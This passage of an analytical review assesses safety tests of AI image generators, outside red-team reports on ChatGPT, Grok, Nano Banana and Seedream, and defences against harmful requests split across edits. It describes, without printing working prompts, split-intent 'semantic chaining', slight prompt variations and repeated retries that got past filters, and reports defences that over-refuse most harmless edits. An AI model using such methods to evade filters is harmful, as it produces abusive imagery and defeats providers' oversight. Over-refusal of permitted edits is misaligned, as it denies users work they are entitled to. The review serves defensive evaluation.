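Lee and colleagues asked models to judge what they had just produced. They call the result the Self-Awareness Score, and define it as

score = (1/N) × the number of outputs for which S(y) = R(y)

Here N is the number of outputs, S(y) is the model's own verdict on output y (safe or unsafe), and R(y) is the verdict of an outside AI judge. The leading models scored around 60%.

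That is not much better than a model could do without recognising harm. Random verdicts would match the judge half the time. Calling every output unsafe would match it about 54% of the time, because that is the share of BAGEL's outputs that were harmful, averaged over the six tasks it supports.

GPT-5 had the lowest risk of any model but also a low score, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that its judgement lags behind its behaviour. The score can't establish this, because it treats missed harm and false alarms alike. About 21% of GPT-5's outputs were harmful, averaged over all seven tasks. If its score were 60%, for example, it would have disagreed with the judge on 40% of outputs. Missed harm could account for at most 21 of those 40 percentage points, so at least 19 would come from outputs that GPT-5 called unsafe and the judge passed.

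Refusals may explain many of these cases. If GPT-5 refused a harmful request and then labelled the exchange unsafe because of what the user had asked for, the judge would still rate the refusal as safe, and GPT-5 would lose points for correctly identifying the harm. Lee and colleagues would need to report missed harm and false alarms separately to settle this.

Another test produced much better results. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) compares a unified model's judgments of generated pictures with human labels in four categories: sexual content, violence, self-harm and shocking images. The model matched the human labels on 78% to 91% of pictures, depending on the category, and caught 81% to 90% of the harmful ones. Detectors built for each category matched the labels less often, on 68% to 83%.

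Harm in these four categories is usually visible in the picture. Lee and colleagues also included forgery and violations of legal rights, which depend more on context, and their score covers text answers as well as pictures. This probably explains part of the difference.

The codebook researchers then used the model's verdicts to retrain part of it, without human labels. On a set of prompts with subtler harms, the share of harmful pictures fell from 37% to 19% for pornography, but only from 17% to 12% for hate speech. Adding human labels made no difference for pornography, but it reduced the rate for hate speech to 10% and the rate for fraud from 17% to 14%. The model's judgement was evidently less reliable for hate speech and fraud, where the harm is less visible.

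Having the request helps an automated judge assess edited pictures. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that summarises the harmful intent of a request and then grades the result against that summary. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 229 edited pictures. When the judge and the human graders had only the picture, they agreed on 80%, because many of the edits were small and hard to interpret alone. For pictures made from text, having the request made no difference. The judge also received the category of harm in advance, which a real service would not have.

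### Recognising harm without refusing

A model's correct judgment of a request prevents harm only if the system acts on it. Peng and colleagues sent 390 harmful picture requests to eight open unified models, which refused none of them. Four of these models refused between 40% and 52% of harmful requests for text. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of these systems, which separates picture generation from the part that would write a refusal. In the formula above, s is zero for these models however well they understand the request, although some requests still fail because the resulting picture is harmless.

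Their ability to refuse in text had often weakened too. Developers usually build a unified model by training an existing language model, called its backbone, to handle pictures. Peng and colleagues measured how likely models were to begin their replies to 630 harmful text prompts with a word typical of refusals. The probability was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, but 17% for Tar-7B and almost zero for BAGEL, two unified models with Qwen2.5-7B as their backbone. These are not refusal rates, because a model can refuse without starting with such a word. But BAGEL also gave a safe response to only 51% of the harmful text requests, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-7B.

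This loss occurred on requests without pictures, so difficulty in reading images cannot explain it. Developers may have to repeat safety training after adding new abilities.

### Whether more capable models are riskier

Lee and colleagues conclude that higher-performing models carry higher risk. For images, they report a correlation of 0.53 between harmful output and GenEval, a benchmark of how accurately a model draws what a prompt describes. That correlation comes from only four open models and does not match the harmful rates they list beside the GenEval scores. The last row of the table below is calculated from the other figures.

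| Model | GenEval score | Harmful, text-to-image only | Harmful, average over supported image tasks | Image tasks supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.68 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 1 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 64.1% | 64.1% | 1 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 0.84 | 59.6% | 42.4% | 4 |
| BAGEL | 0.88 | 66.8% | 60.7% | 3 |
| *Correlation with GenEval* | | 0.53 | −0.28 | |

Lee and colleagues report each model's average over the tasks it supports, and these averages give a negative correlation. The published correlation of 0.53 matches the text-to-image rates, so they probably calculated it from those. Text-to-image is the fairer comparison because all four models attempted the same task. UniWorld-V1 has a low average largely because it also supports composition and multi-turn editing, where open models often fail to follow the request.

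Even so, four models are too few to support a general claim. If drawing ability and harm were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 47% of the time.

For text answers, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between harm and a benchmark of multimodal understanding. The correlation calculated from the printed rates is about 0.90, again from only four models. Show-o, the weakest of the four, gave no harmful answers when the request appeared as writing in a picture. It had not refused these requests either, since its average risk rating was 1.00, the score for a harmless answer. It probably could not read them. This gives the first view limited support, since a model must understand a request to carry it out.

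The appendix that expands on the claim also compares Show-o with its successor, Show-o2. The harmful rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1% for text requests, but only from 60.6% to 65.8% for pictures made from text, about as much as sampling error could produce.

Show-o2 differs from Show-o in much more than general ability. Its backbone is Qwen2.5-7B instead of Microsoft's Phi-1.5, and it generates pictures by a different method. Lee and colleagues suspect that the new backbone caused part of the rise, which would make this a comparison of two language models as much as of two generations of Show-o.

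Unified models built on the same backbone can also differ widely in how safely they respond. Peng and colleagues tested three built on Qwen2.5-7B. BAGEL responded safely to 51% of harmful text requests, Tar-7B to 66% and Show-o2 to 89%. How developers trained the unified model evidently mattered a great deal. Show-o2 also looks much safer in this test than in Lee and colleagues' test, possibly because Lee and colleagues worded their text requests to seem innocent.

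Better evidence that understanding a request makes a model more vulnerable comes from tasks in which the model must combine several inputs. In Lee and colleagues' composition test, the open models produced harmful pictures 27.6% of the time on average, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial systems, even though only the commercial systems had filters. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often did not understand what to combine.

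That explanation rarely applies to newer image generators. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for pictures that may look ordinary but could serve a harmful purpose, and the generators seldom refused. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 followed the prompts most closely, and 94.6% of its assessed pictures scored above 4 out of 5 for realising the harmful target. These scores cover only returned pictures, so they measure how completely a model carried out the requests it accepted. The results illustrate the first view in cases where safeguards do not recognise the harm.

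A model can also become more capable without becoming riskier. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and the larger version of the newer Images 2.5 on the same adversarial prompts. The share that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, even though the newer model keeps more detail when it edits. Ma and colleagues found wide differences in safety among five commercial models that answered questions about text and pictures. Under attack, GPT-5.2 scored 97% for safety, Gemini 3 Pro 75% and Doubao 1.8 59%. All five could interpret both kinds of input, so comprehension alone cannot explain the differences.

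### Whether reasoning first makes models safer

Early studies of models that take pictures and answer in text found that models that reason before answering refuse less reliably, although they should refuse more reliably if recognition depends on inference. *SafeMLRM* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 37.44% more often against multimodal reasoning models than against the models they were built from, a loss it calls a "reasoning tax". But some models corrected themselves, and 16.23% of the unsafe reasoning steps still ended in a safe answer.

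Those comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of the extra training that taught the models to reason. A cleaner test switches reasoning on and off in the same model. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) does this for three sizes of Qwen3, a text model, using 2,000 harmful requests. The table also includes two commercial systems from tests described earlier in the report.

| System | Outcome measured | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
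|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful text answers | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | Harmful text answers | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Harmful text answers | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Successful attempts in conversation | 88.3% | 43.5% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Prohibited pictures before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |

Reasoning made all three Qwen models worse and both commercial systems better. The rates cannot be compared between systems, but the opposite directions suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on how developers trained each model to use it.

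Several attempts to repair the loss support this explanation. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that steering only the early steps of a model's reasoning restored its safety without reducing its reasoning ability. If so, the model still had much of what it needed to recognise the harm, but its reasoning had started in the wrong direction. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) describes a training method in which the model reflects on its unsafe attempts, corrects them, and learns from the corrected versions.

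Such training can also make a model refuse too much. *Think in Safety* (2025) introduces examples that teach models to reason about safety before they answer. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) shows a model trained by that method refusing harmless requests that contained pictures. It attributes the problem to copying another model's reasoning, because the student also copies its teacher's threshold for refusing. In its own method, the model generates its own training examples, and the paper reports a better balance between stopping attacks and answering harmless requests.

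For image generation, the main evidence is OpenAI's test of Images 2.0. OpenAI credits thinking mode's lower rate to its training in safe completions. The second view predicts this, since a model must recognise the harmful part of a request before replacing that part with something safe. But thinking mode also adds web search and other tools, so the test does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

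The benefit almost disappeared once OpenAI applied its filters. In either mode, about 1% of pictures were then prohibited but not blocked. Thinking mode prevented many prohibited pictures, but the filters might have caught most of these anyway.

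## Reports by outside testers on commercial services in 2026

Companies that test AI systems also reported failures of commercial image services in 2026. NeuralTrust named semantic chaining, Mindgard obtained graphic pictures from ChatGPT and Grok, and White Circle measured how often single text prompts got past the checks on OpenAI's and Google's models. Their evidence ranges from a few screenshots to rates based on human review.

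### NeuralTrust's screenshots

On 29 January, Pignati (2026) reported in *Semantic Chaining* that NeuralTrust had got Grok 4, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 to produce prohibited images through a series of edits that each looked permitted. He added that the same method could put prohibited text into an image.

His evidence consists of nine screenshots.

| Service | Failed attempts shown | Successful attempts shown |
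|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1 | 1 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0 | 1 |

Pignati does not report a success rate, how many requests he tried, or whether any other service resisted the method. The Seedream result is the weakest because no screenshot shows that service refusing a request. When Ma and colleagues sent Seedream 4.5 openly harmful prompts that same month, more than half produced harmful pictures. A user might therefore have got the same picture by asking directly.

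A failed attempt paired with a successful one is better evidence, but a single pair can easily arise by chance. Suppose that splitting a request makes no difference, and that every attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that the direct attempt fails and the split one succeeds is then

p(1 − p)

which is never more than 25%. One pair, as for Nano Banana Pro, is therefore weak evidence. Three such pairs in three tries, as for Grok, would have at most a 1.6% chance of occurring by luck. But if Pignati tried 12 pairs and showed only the ones that worked, luck alone could produce about three.

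Pignati acknowledges that the failed and successful attempts also differed in how they presented the request. Even many such pairs could not separate the effect of splitting the request from the effect of presenting it differently.

His general claim is still plausible because larger studies, such as Lee and colleagues' test of Gemini 2.5, found the same weakness in related services. None of the studies described above tested Grok's image generator with split requests, so the three pairs are the main evidence about Grok.

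NeuralTrust also has a commercial interest in the result. Pignati presents the company's browser-based control as the only effective way to stop such requests before they reach a model, but he reports no test of it.

### Whether the chain needs several messages

In TechTalks' *How ‘semantic chaining’ jailbreaks image generation models*, Pignati says the weakness also affects developer interfaces, even when a single message contains all the operations. In that case, a check on the message fails to detect the combined meaning of the user's words even though it has all of them.

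Pignati attributes the attack's success to a safety layer that checks each operation separately and never reassesses the overall result. This is an inference, because NeuralTrust tested the publicly available services and could not inspect their checks.

He also told TechTalks that giving the safety layer a longer context is unlikely to solve the problem. Leng and colleagues' monitor reread all of a user's prompts, and its success suggests that he is too pessimistic, at least for some content. But that monitor was a general-purpose model that could reason about the story as a whole, and a simple word filter might gain much less from the same text.

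### The claims to be first and to need four steps

In 2024, Wang and colleagues published tests of multi-step image editing on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then leading models, that were much larger and better documented than Pignati's. Pignati calls semantic chaining the most fully documented attack of its kind and the first confirmed to work on frontier models, but neither claim holds for multi-step image editing in general.

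Pignati also states that the technique requires at least four steps. Wang and colleagues used only two in their main test, and many of those sequences succeeded.

NeuralTrust could reply that "semantic chaining" refers only to its own pattern, which by definition needs four steps and which it may well have been the first to show on these three models. But then neither claim would apply to the broader weakness. A monitor that waited for a fourth step would miss the two-step sequences that had already worked in 2024.

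### Disclosure and the NIST categories

Security researchers usually tell a company about a weakness before publishing it, to give the company time to respond. Pignati gives two accounts of whether NeuralTrust did this. His timeline says that NeuralTrust notified the affected providers' security teams in January 2026, but a separate note says that NeuralTrust is still reviewing the status of disclosure and will add the dates once it has confirmed them. Both statements were still in the article after NeuralTrust reviewed it in September.

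The two accounts might be compatible if NeuralTrust sent the notices but had not confirmed the details. Pignati does not say on which day any notice was sent or quote a reply from Google, ByteDance or Grok's developer. Even if the timeline is right, the providers had at most four weeks before publication.

Pignati also classifies semantic chaining under AI 600-1, a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, but he misnames one of its categories. He calls it "Obscene, Degrading, and Harmful Content". NIST's contents list, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, has "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content".

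The two sources differ on the category's scope as well as its title. Pignati describes it as covering almost any harmful, illegal or unethical output that testing fails to prevent. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a narrower category, centred on intimate images of adults made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. Many prohibited pictures, such as a political forgery, would fit Pignati's description but not the law firm's. Organisations planning their testing around the framework should take the definitions from NIST's own document.

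### Mindgard's findings on ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported two problems with ChatGPT in 2026. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), Mindgard found on 1 January that it could get ChatGPT to produce sexualised pictures of real and invented people. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes this case as taking several steps, which makes it the closer of the two to semantic chaining.

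The second problem needed only one prompt. In May, Mindgard's researchers slightly changed a harmless prompt that was popular online, and ChatGPT produced graphic sexual and violent pictures. Mindgard stresses in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that the prompt was open-ended and did not ask for such images.

The BBC reported the finding in June. According to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The newspaper names the model as GPT-5.4, but that is a language model, and the pictures probably came from Images 2.0, which OpenAI released on 21 April.

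This case differs from split intent because the model itself supplied the prohibited content, so even a perfect check of the user's words would have found little. But the finished pictures were openly graphic, and OpenAI's output monitor evidently failed to block some of them.

Mindgard's pictures do not contradict OpenAI's published figures. In the April test of Images 2.0's instant mode, about 0.9% of the pictures were prohibited and would have got past both layers of checks. If attempts were independent, a tester using similar prompts would have an even chance of getting at least one such picture within about 80 tries. Mindgard does not report how many attempts it made, so its pictures show that the failure was possible but not how common it was.

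### A fix that a small change defeated

By July, Mindgard had tested ChatGPT again and found that a minor variation of the prompt still worked. It inferred that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such pictures. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with a stronger fix that sometimes fails. To tell the two apart, Mindgard would have to send the same set of variations many times before and after the change and compare how often they worked.

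Mindgard found on 11 June that the same prompt worked on Grok. It wrote to the safety address of Grok's developer the next day, received an automated response, and published on 14 July.

Axios journalists tried the prompt themselves and report in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that Grok repeatedly refused, although a video from the researchers showed the prompt working over the preceding weekend. Mindgard answered that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If the prompt worked one time in ten, a journalist who tried it five times would see only refusals 59% of the time, while a researcher who tried it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

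SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, did not respond to Axios. It warns in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse input may lead to "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". That warning does not fit Mindgard's finding very well, because the researchers say the prompt never explicitly requested sexual or violent content.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people with Grok. Mindgard's February case had already involved pictures of real people in ChatGPT. Garraghan also suggested that differences in training material might explain why Grok's pictures looked more stylised than ChatGPT's, but Mindgard published no measurements that would test this.

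### White Circle's measurements

White Circle's results come closest to showing how often the checks fail, which screenshots do not reveal. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, tested DALL·E 3 and GPT Image 2 from OpenAI and Nano Banana 2 from Google using only text prompts, with no reference pictures or series of edits. They sent each prompt three times and counted it as a success if at least one picture broke the rule.

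The nudity rates count only pictures that people confirmed as explicit. For nearly all the other results, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied an automated judge's flag rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed in a sample. The last column below gives OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.0, the product that uses GPT Image 2. These are the shares of adversarial prompts that led to a prohibited picture no check stopped.

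| Prohibited content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 | OpenAI's own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% | 2.07% (all sexual content) |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 1.93% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 0.36% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 1.51% (all self-harm) |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 1.51% (all self-harm) |

No model had the lowest rate in every category. GPT Image 2 did best on nudity but far worse than DALL·E 3 on graphic violence. Part of that difference may come from the test, because the researchers used a different language model to write the prompts for two of DALL·E 3's categories.

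OpenAI's figures are rates per picture, while White Circle's are the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in three tries, so the two aren't directly comparable. For nudity, 3.3% of prompts succeeded, which means at least a third of that, or 1.1% of pictures, were prohibited. This is compatible with OpenAI's 2.07%. For hate, the minimum is about 10% of pictures, nearly 30 times OpenAI's rate.

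The gap probably arises partly because Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted their prompts to what had worked, while OpenAI used a fixed set. The adapted prompts show what a persistent attacker might achieve. The two teams also defined hate differently, and White Circle tested the developer interface, which may not apply every check that ChatGPT does. White Circle's reviewers agreed less on hate than on any other category, and only one person labelled the sample used to adjust GPT Image 2's rate.

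### How the automated judge changed the results

Before the adjustment, Nano Banana 2 appeared to fail about equally often on graphic violence (54.9%) and self-injury (50.5%). People confirmed 93% of the cases the judge flagged for self-injury but only 38% of those it flagged for violence, where a red liquid may not be blood. After the adjustment, the failure rate for violence was less than half the rate for self-injury.

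The adjustment removes false alarms but does not add prohibited pictures that the judge missed. In a sample from DALL·E 3, the judge missed 16% to 63% of the confirmed violations, depending on the category. These misses probably bias the adjusted rates downward.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also rescored attacks from earlier research. One had appeared to work for 17 of 33 prompts on DALL·E 3 when scored with a nudity detector, but the new judge accepted only 3 of 990 pictures. They present this as a fall from 52% to 0.3%, but the first figure counts prompts and the second counts pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the comparable fall is from 52% to no more than 9%. That is still large enough to cast doubt on attack success rates based only on an automated detector. Wang and colleagues' results for split requests do not have this weakness, because people judged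 the pictures.

### How much splitting adds when single prompts also work

White Circle's prompts and Mindgard's second ChatGPT case show that a user can get a prohibited picture without splitting the request. Splitting mainly weakens the checks that run before the output image is checked.

OpenAI's April card allows a rough estimate of the effect of splitting requests. If splitting made the prompt layer useless and changed nothing else, the share of prohibited pictures that reach users would rise from 3.9% to 12.7% in instant mode and from 12.5% to 23.1% in thinking mode.

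The estimate would be too low if the model refused fewer split requests, or if a chain of edits produced pictures that were harder for the image layer to recognise. It would be too high if the model failed to follow the edits and drew something harmless, as the open models in Lee and colleagues' tests often did. Either way, a service that fixed only its handling of split requests would still be exposed to single prompts that get past the image layer.

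### Fixes since the reports

Providers seem to block particular prompts once they become known. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that prompts that used to work on commercial services have often stopped working. This approach seems limited, since Mindgard found that ChatGPT blocked one version of a prompt while a close variation still worked.

In September, OpenAI released Images 2.5, which analyzes pictures and prompts together, as described earlier. This is the published change most relevant to split intent, but OpenAI does not connect it to any of these reports. The company's fixed test gives some indication of progress on the kinds of pictures Mindgard obtained.

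| Prohibited pictures that no check stopped | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5, larger model (Sunburst) | Images 2.5, second model (Flare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| All categories | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

Sunburst's rates are lower in all three rows, but none of the differences is statistically significant. OpenAI does not state whether the test included Mindgard's prompt or variations of it. White Circle tested GPT Image 2, so its rates do not apply to the newer models.

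No provider has announced a fix for semantic chaining on the three services in NeuralTrust's report. Later tests suggest the broader weakness remained. Ye and colleagues, who also tested GPT Image 2 from April, found that most split requests still produced seriously harmful edits on Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro, a successor to the model NeuralTrust tested. They sent each request in a single message, so their results do not show whether NeuralTrust's chains of edits would still work.

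SpaceXAI has not said whether it changed Grok after either report. The refusals Axios encountered in July could reflect a partial fix or the ordinary variation that Mindgard described.

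## Defences that judge the whole request or the finished image

A service can make up for the limits of text-based moderation by checking more of the request at once or by checking the finished image. Researchers and companies have tested session checks, models that describe and judge a picture before drawing it, intent reconstruction, and output image checks. Each can stop split requests that a per-message text check would allow. Less is known about how often they block harmless requests, because many tests measure only how many harmful ones they stop.

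If a service forbids pictures of a hedgehog holding an umbrella, a user could ask for a hedgehog in a garden, then upload a photograph of an umbrella and type "put this in its paw". This splits the request across messages and between text and images.

| Defence | What it receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Session check, words only | Both typed messages | Cannot succeed, because no message mentions the umbrella |
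| Session check, words and pictures | Both messages and both pictures | Work out what "this" and "its" refer to |
| Description and judgement by the model | Whatever the image model receives | Predict the picture correctly, then refuse |
| Intent reconstruction | The latest message and both pictures | State the complete edit, then judge it |
| Output image check | The finished picture | Recognise a hedgehog holding an umbrella |

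### Checks on the whole session

The best measured session check is Leng and colleagues' monitor, which reread all of a user's prompts. When part of the story was in an uploaded picture, the monitor received that picture too. A session check for an image editor would also need both the images and the text.

Long sessions give a check more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly stops a harmless message with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless session of n messages at some point is

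1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Leng and colleagues' sessions had two to five prompts. If the average was 3.5, the monitor's false alarm rate of 1.82% per session corresponds to about 0.5% per message. At that rate, the monitor would have about a 10% chance of interrupting a user who made 20 harmless edits. Errors within one conversation are probably not independent, so the real chance may be lower. Still, a test on short sessions is likely to understate how often the monitor would wrongly interrupt people in long ones.

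Rereading also takes more computation as a session grows. A monitor that rereads the whole session at every step reads n(n + 1)/2 messages over a session of n. That is 15 messages for a session of five and 210 for a session of 20, while a per-message check would read only 20. A provider can save some of this work by storing the model's calculations on earlier messages. It could also check only the most recent messages and the current picture, but it might then miss earlier messages that explain what the user is trying to make.

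A session check has no access to what happened in other sessions. If the user saves the hedgehog picture and uploads it to a new conversation, the check has the result of the earlier request but not its wording. Reviewing an account's activity over time can help. OpenAI does this for biological misuse, and it includes its image monitor's verdicts among the signals it uses to detect repeated misuse. It gives no catch rate or false alarm rate for this review.

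### Having the model describe and judge the picture first

Wang and colleagues proposed think-twice prompting, which uses the service's own model as the check. They added an instruction after the user's request, asking the model to describe the picture before generating it, decide whether it was safe to generate, or do both. They tested each version on 40 split sequences that had produced harmful pictures on all four services. The table shows the share of sequences that no longer produced harmful pictures.

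| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the picture | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Judge its safety | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Describe and judge | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Asking the model to describe the picture had almost no effect on the two OpenAI services. The description put the complete result into words, but the instruction didn't tell the model to act on it. Most of the improvement came from asking for a judgement. Adding a description stopped only about five more of the 160 attempts, which could easily be chance.

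Some of these sequences might have failed on a second try without any added instruction. Wang and colleagues list the defence success rate without a defence as zero, but only because they chose sequences that had already worked. On the OpenAI services, chance failures must have been rare, since 79 of the 80 attempts with only a description still produced a harmful picture. On the Gemini services, chance could account for part of the 55% and 48%. Chance can't plausibly explain the results for judging safety.

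The study and its appendix contain no test on harmless requests. This is a serious omission, because a model that must check for danger before making each picture may start to refuse ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues do acknowledge that writing a description each time is inefficient.

They also had to add the instruction to the user's message because they could not change the services' system prompts, the standing instructions a provider gives its model. A provider would probably put the instruction in the system prompt, where its effect might differ. The defence also depends on the model correctly predicting what its picture will show. In Aerni and colleagues' experiments with film posters, models drew details they could not describe accurately.

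### Reconstructing the intended edit

Hou and colleagues developed a similar defence, which they call introspection, for image editors. Before the editor draws, its vision-language component, which reads the pictures and text, predicts whether the edited image would be safe. The component reuses its earlier calculations on the request, so it does not have to process the inputs twice.

Introspection made an open Qwen editor, which otherwise refused nothing, reject about a third of harmful requests whose instructions were in the picture, and the high-risk ratio fell from 90.3% to 61.7%. The defence stopped 92% of requests in one category and none in another.

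Ye and colleagues extended introspection by making the model first write out the target, action and detail of the intended edit. For the hedgehog, the target is its paw, the action is to add something, and the detail is an umbrella. The model then predicts the result and decides whether to allow the edit.

This method was compared with two alternatives on the 766 harmful edits described earlier. One was a general reconstruction, which states the whole edit in one field. The other was a multimodal guardrail, which uses one small model to describe the request and another to classify the description as safe or unsafe.

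| Defence | Split requests rejected | Same edits, instruction in the picture | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal guardrail | 65.0% | 70.0% | 1.24 s |
| Introspection | 68.4% | 76.1% | 5.70 s |
| General reconstruction | 86.3% | – | 4.02 s |
| Three-part reconstruction | 93.1% | 96.0% | 4.37 s |

Splitting the request lowered the rejection rates by only 3 to 8 percentage points, whereas the rejection rate of the guardrail that relied on extracted text fell to 4.1%. Of the 53 requests that passed three-part reconstruction, only 18 led to a seriously harmful edit on an open Qwen editor. This lowered the editor's high-risk ratio from 54.3% to 2.4%.

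Introspection rejected more than twice the share of in-picture requests here that it did in Hou and colleagues' own test. The two teams used different cases and different versions of the Qwen editor. A defence's rejection rate may therefore change considerably when either the model or the test set changes.

The multimodal guardrail is the fastest, but the provider has to run two additional models. It also seems to lose information when it turns pictures into descriptions. When the instruction was written in the picture, the classifier rejected 78.2% of requests when given the extracted words and 70.0% when given a description. A guardrail could send the classifier both.

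The other defences use the editor's own component, so they need no additional models, but they take longer. Introspection was slower than reconstruction because its answers were longer, at about 167 tokens compared with 124. Hou and colleagues call its extra computation negligible, but a delay of several seconds would be noticeable in a fast product. OpenAI says the faster version of Images 2.6 can generate a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. The systems run on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

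### What the high rejection rate costs

To measure false alarms, Ye and colleagues made 100 harmless split requests, ten for each category of harm. They kept the source pictures, the phrases naming the target and the format of the second picture, but replaced the harmful edit with a harmless one. Three-part reconstruction accepted only 11 of them.

For this result, the researchers instructed the model to reject an edit unless the edited image was definitely safe and legal, and not to assume that the user had permission. People rarely supply proof that they own a photograph or have permission to alter it, so this strict rule can block a large share of ordinary edits. Ye and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, under which missing proof of permission was not enough to reject a request.

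The table gives results for both defences tested this way. A defence is useful only if it rejects harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so the last column gives the difference between the two rejection rates.

| Defence and criterion | Harmful rejected | Harmless rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection, original | 68.4% | 56% | 12 points |
| Introspection, looser | 48.7% | 45% | 4 points |
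| Three-part reconstruction, strict | 93.1% | 89% | 4 points |
| Three-part reconstruction, looser | 66.8% | 40% | 27 points |

The strict version rejected nearly everything. Its rejection rates for harmful and harmless requests differed by 4 points, which is within sampling error, so this test does not establish that it could tell the two apart. Part of the difference also comes from the mix of categories. The harmless set had equal numbers in each category, and weighting the harmful categories equally lowers their rejection rate to 91.1%.

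With the looser criterion, the same method distinguished the two groups much better. It also beat the looser version of introspection by 18 points on harmful requests, without rejecting more harmless ones. This is better evidence for reconstruction than the 93.1%, although the instructions for the two methods differed in other ways.

Ye and colleagues did not report how often general reconstruction or the multimodal guardrail accepted harmless requests. General reconstruction used the same strict criterion, so it probably blocked many harmless requests too. The rise from 86.3% to 93.1% might mean that writing the edit in three parts helps a model recognise harm, or only that it makes the model more likely to reject any request.

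### The trade-off in 10,000 requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 split requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that Ye and colleagues' rates apply.

| Outcome | Strict criterion | Looser criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 93 | 67 |
| Harmful requests allowed | 7 | 33 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 8,811 | 3,960 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 1,089 | 5,940 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.0% | 1.7% |

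Harmful requests make up 1% of all requests and about 1% of those the strict check blocks, so the provider can infer almost nothing about a user from a block. The looser criterion lets through 26 more harmful requests and 4,851 more harmless ones, or about 184 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Few providers could accept automatic blocking at either setting. The looser verdict might be more useful for deciding which requests need a slower check, since a mistake would then delay a legitimate edit instead of blocking it. The provider would still have to run that check on about 40% of requests.

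These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but they do not predict error rates in ordinary use. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones and used the same source pictures. Most people's edits are much further from breaking any rule, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower. But the harmful requests all came from one benchmark with a consistent format, so a user who changed the format after a refusal might get past the check more often than 7% or 33% of the time.

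The harmless sample is also small, so for the looser criterion, sampling error alone could put the number of harmless requests blocked between about 3,000 and 4,900. The 1% share of harmful requests is an assumption, and if the true share is lower, an even larger proportion of the blocks would be mistaken.

A provider has to measure false alarms on live traffic as well as on a test set. OpenAI's model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images has one section on offline evaluation and another on interpreting precision (the share of flagged images that are prohibited) in online evaluation.

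Even a low false positive rate affects many people on a large service. If 1% of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week came from harmless split requests, a check that blocked 40% of those requests would stop 16 million images a week. A check that blocked 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer text filter flagged live traffic, would stop 20,000.

### Checking the finished picture

An output check examines the finished image regardless of how the user split the request, so it is the most direct defence against split intent when the rule concerns what the image shows.

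OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 partly shows how well the image layer works after earlier checks have failed, because OpenAI reports what the prompt and image layers caught separately and together. The second and third rows of figures below are calculated from those results.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the image layer, all prohibited pictures | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prohibited pictures that the prompt layer missed | 156 | 242 |
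| Share of those that the image layer caught | 83% | 76% |

The image layer was nearly as effective on pictures whose prompts had passed the text check as it was overall. This is encouraging for split requests, where the text check may receive almost nothing useful. But OpenAI does not say that any test prompts were split, and pictures made through a long series of edits could be harder to judge.

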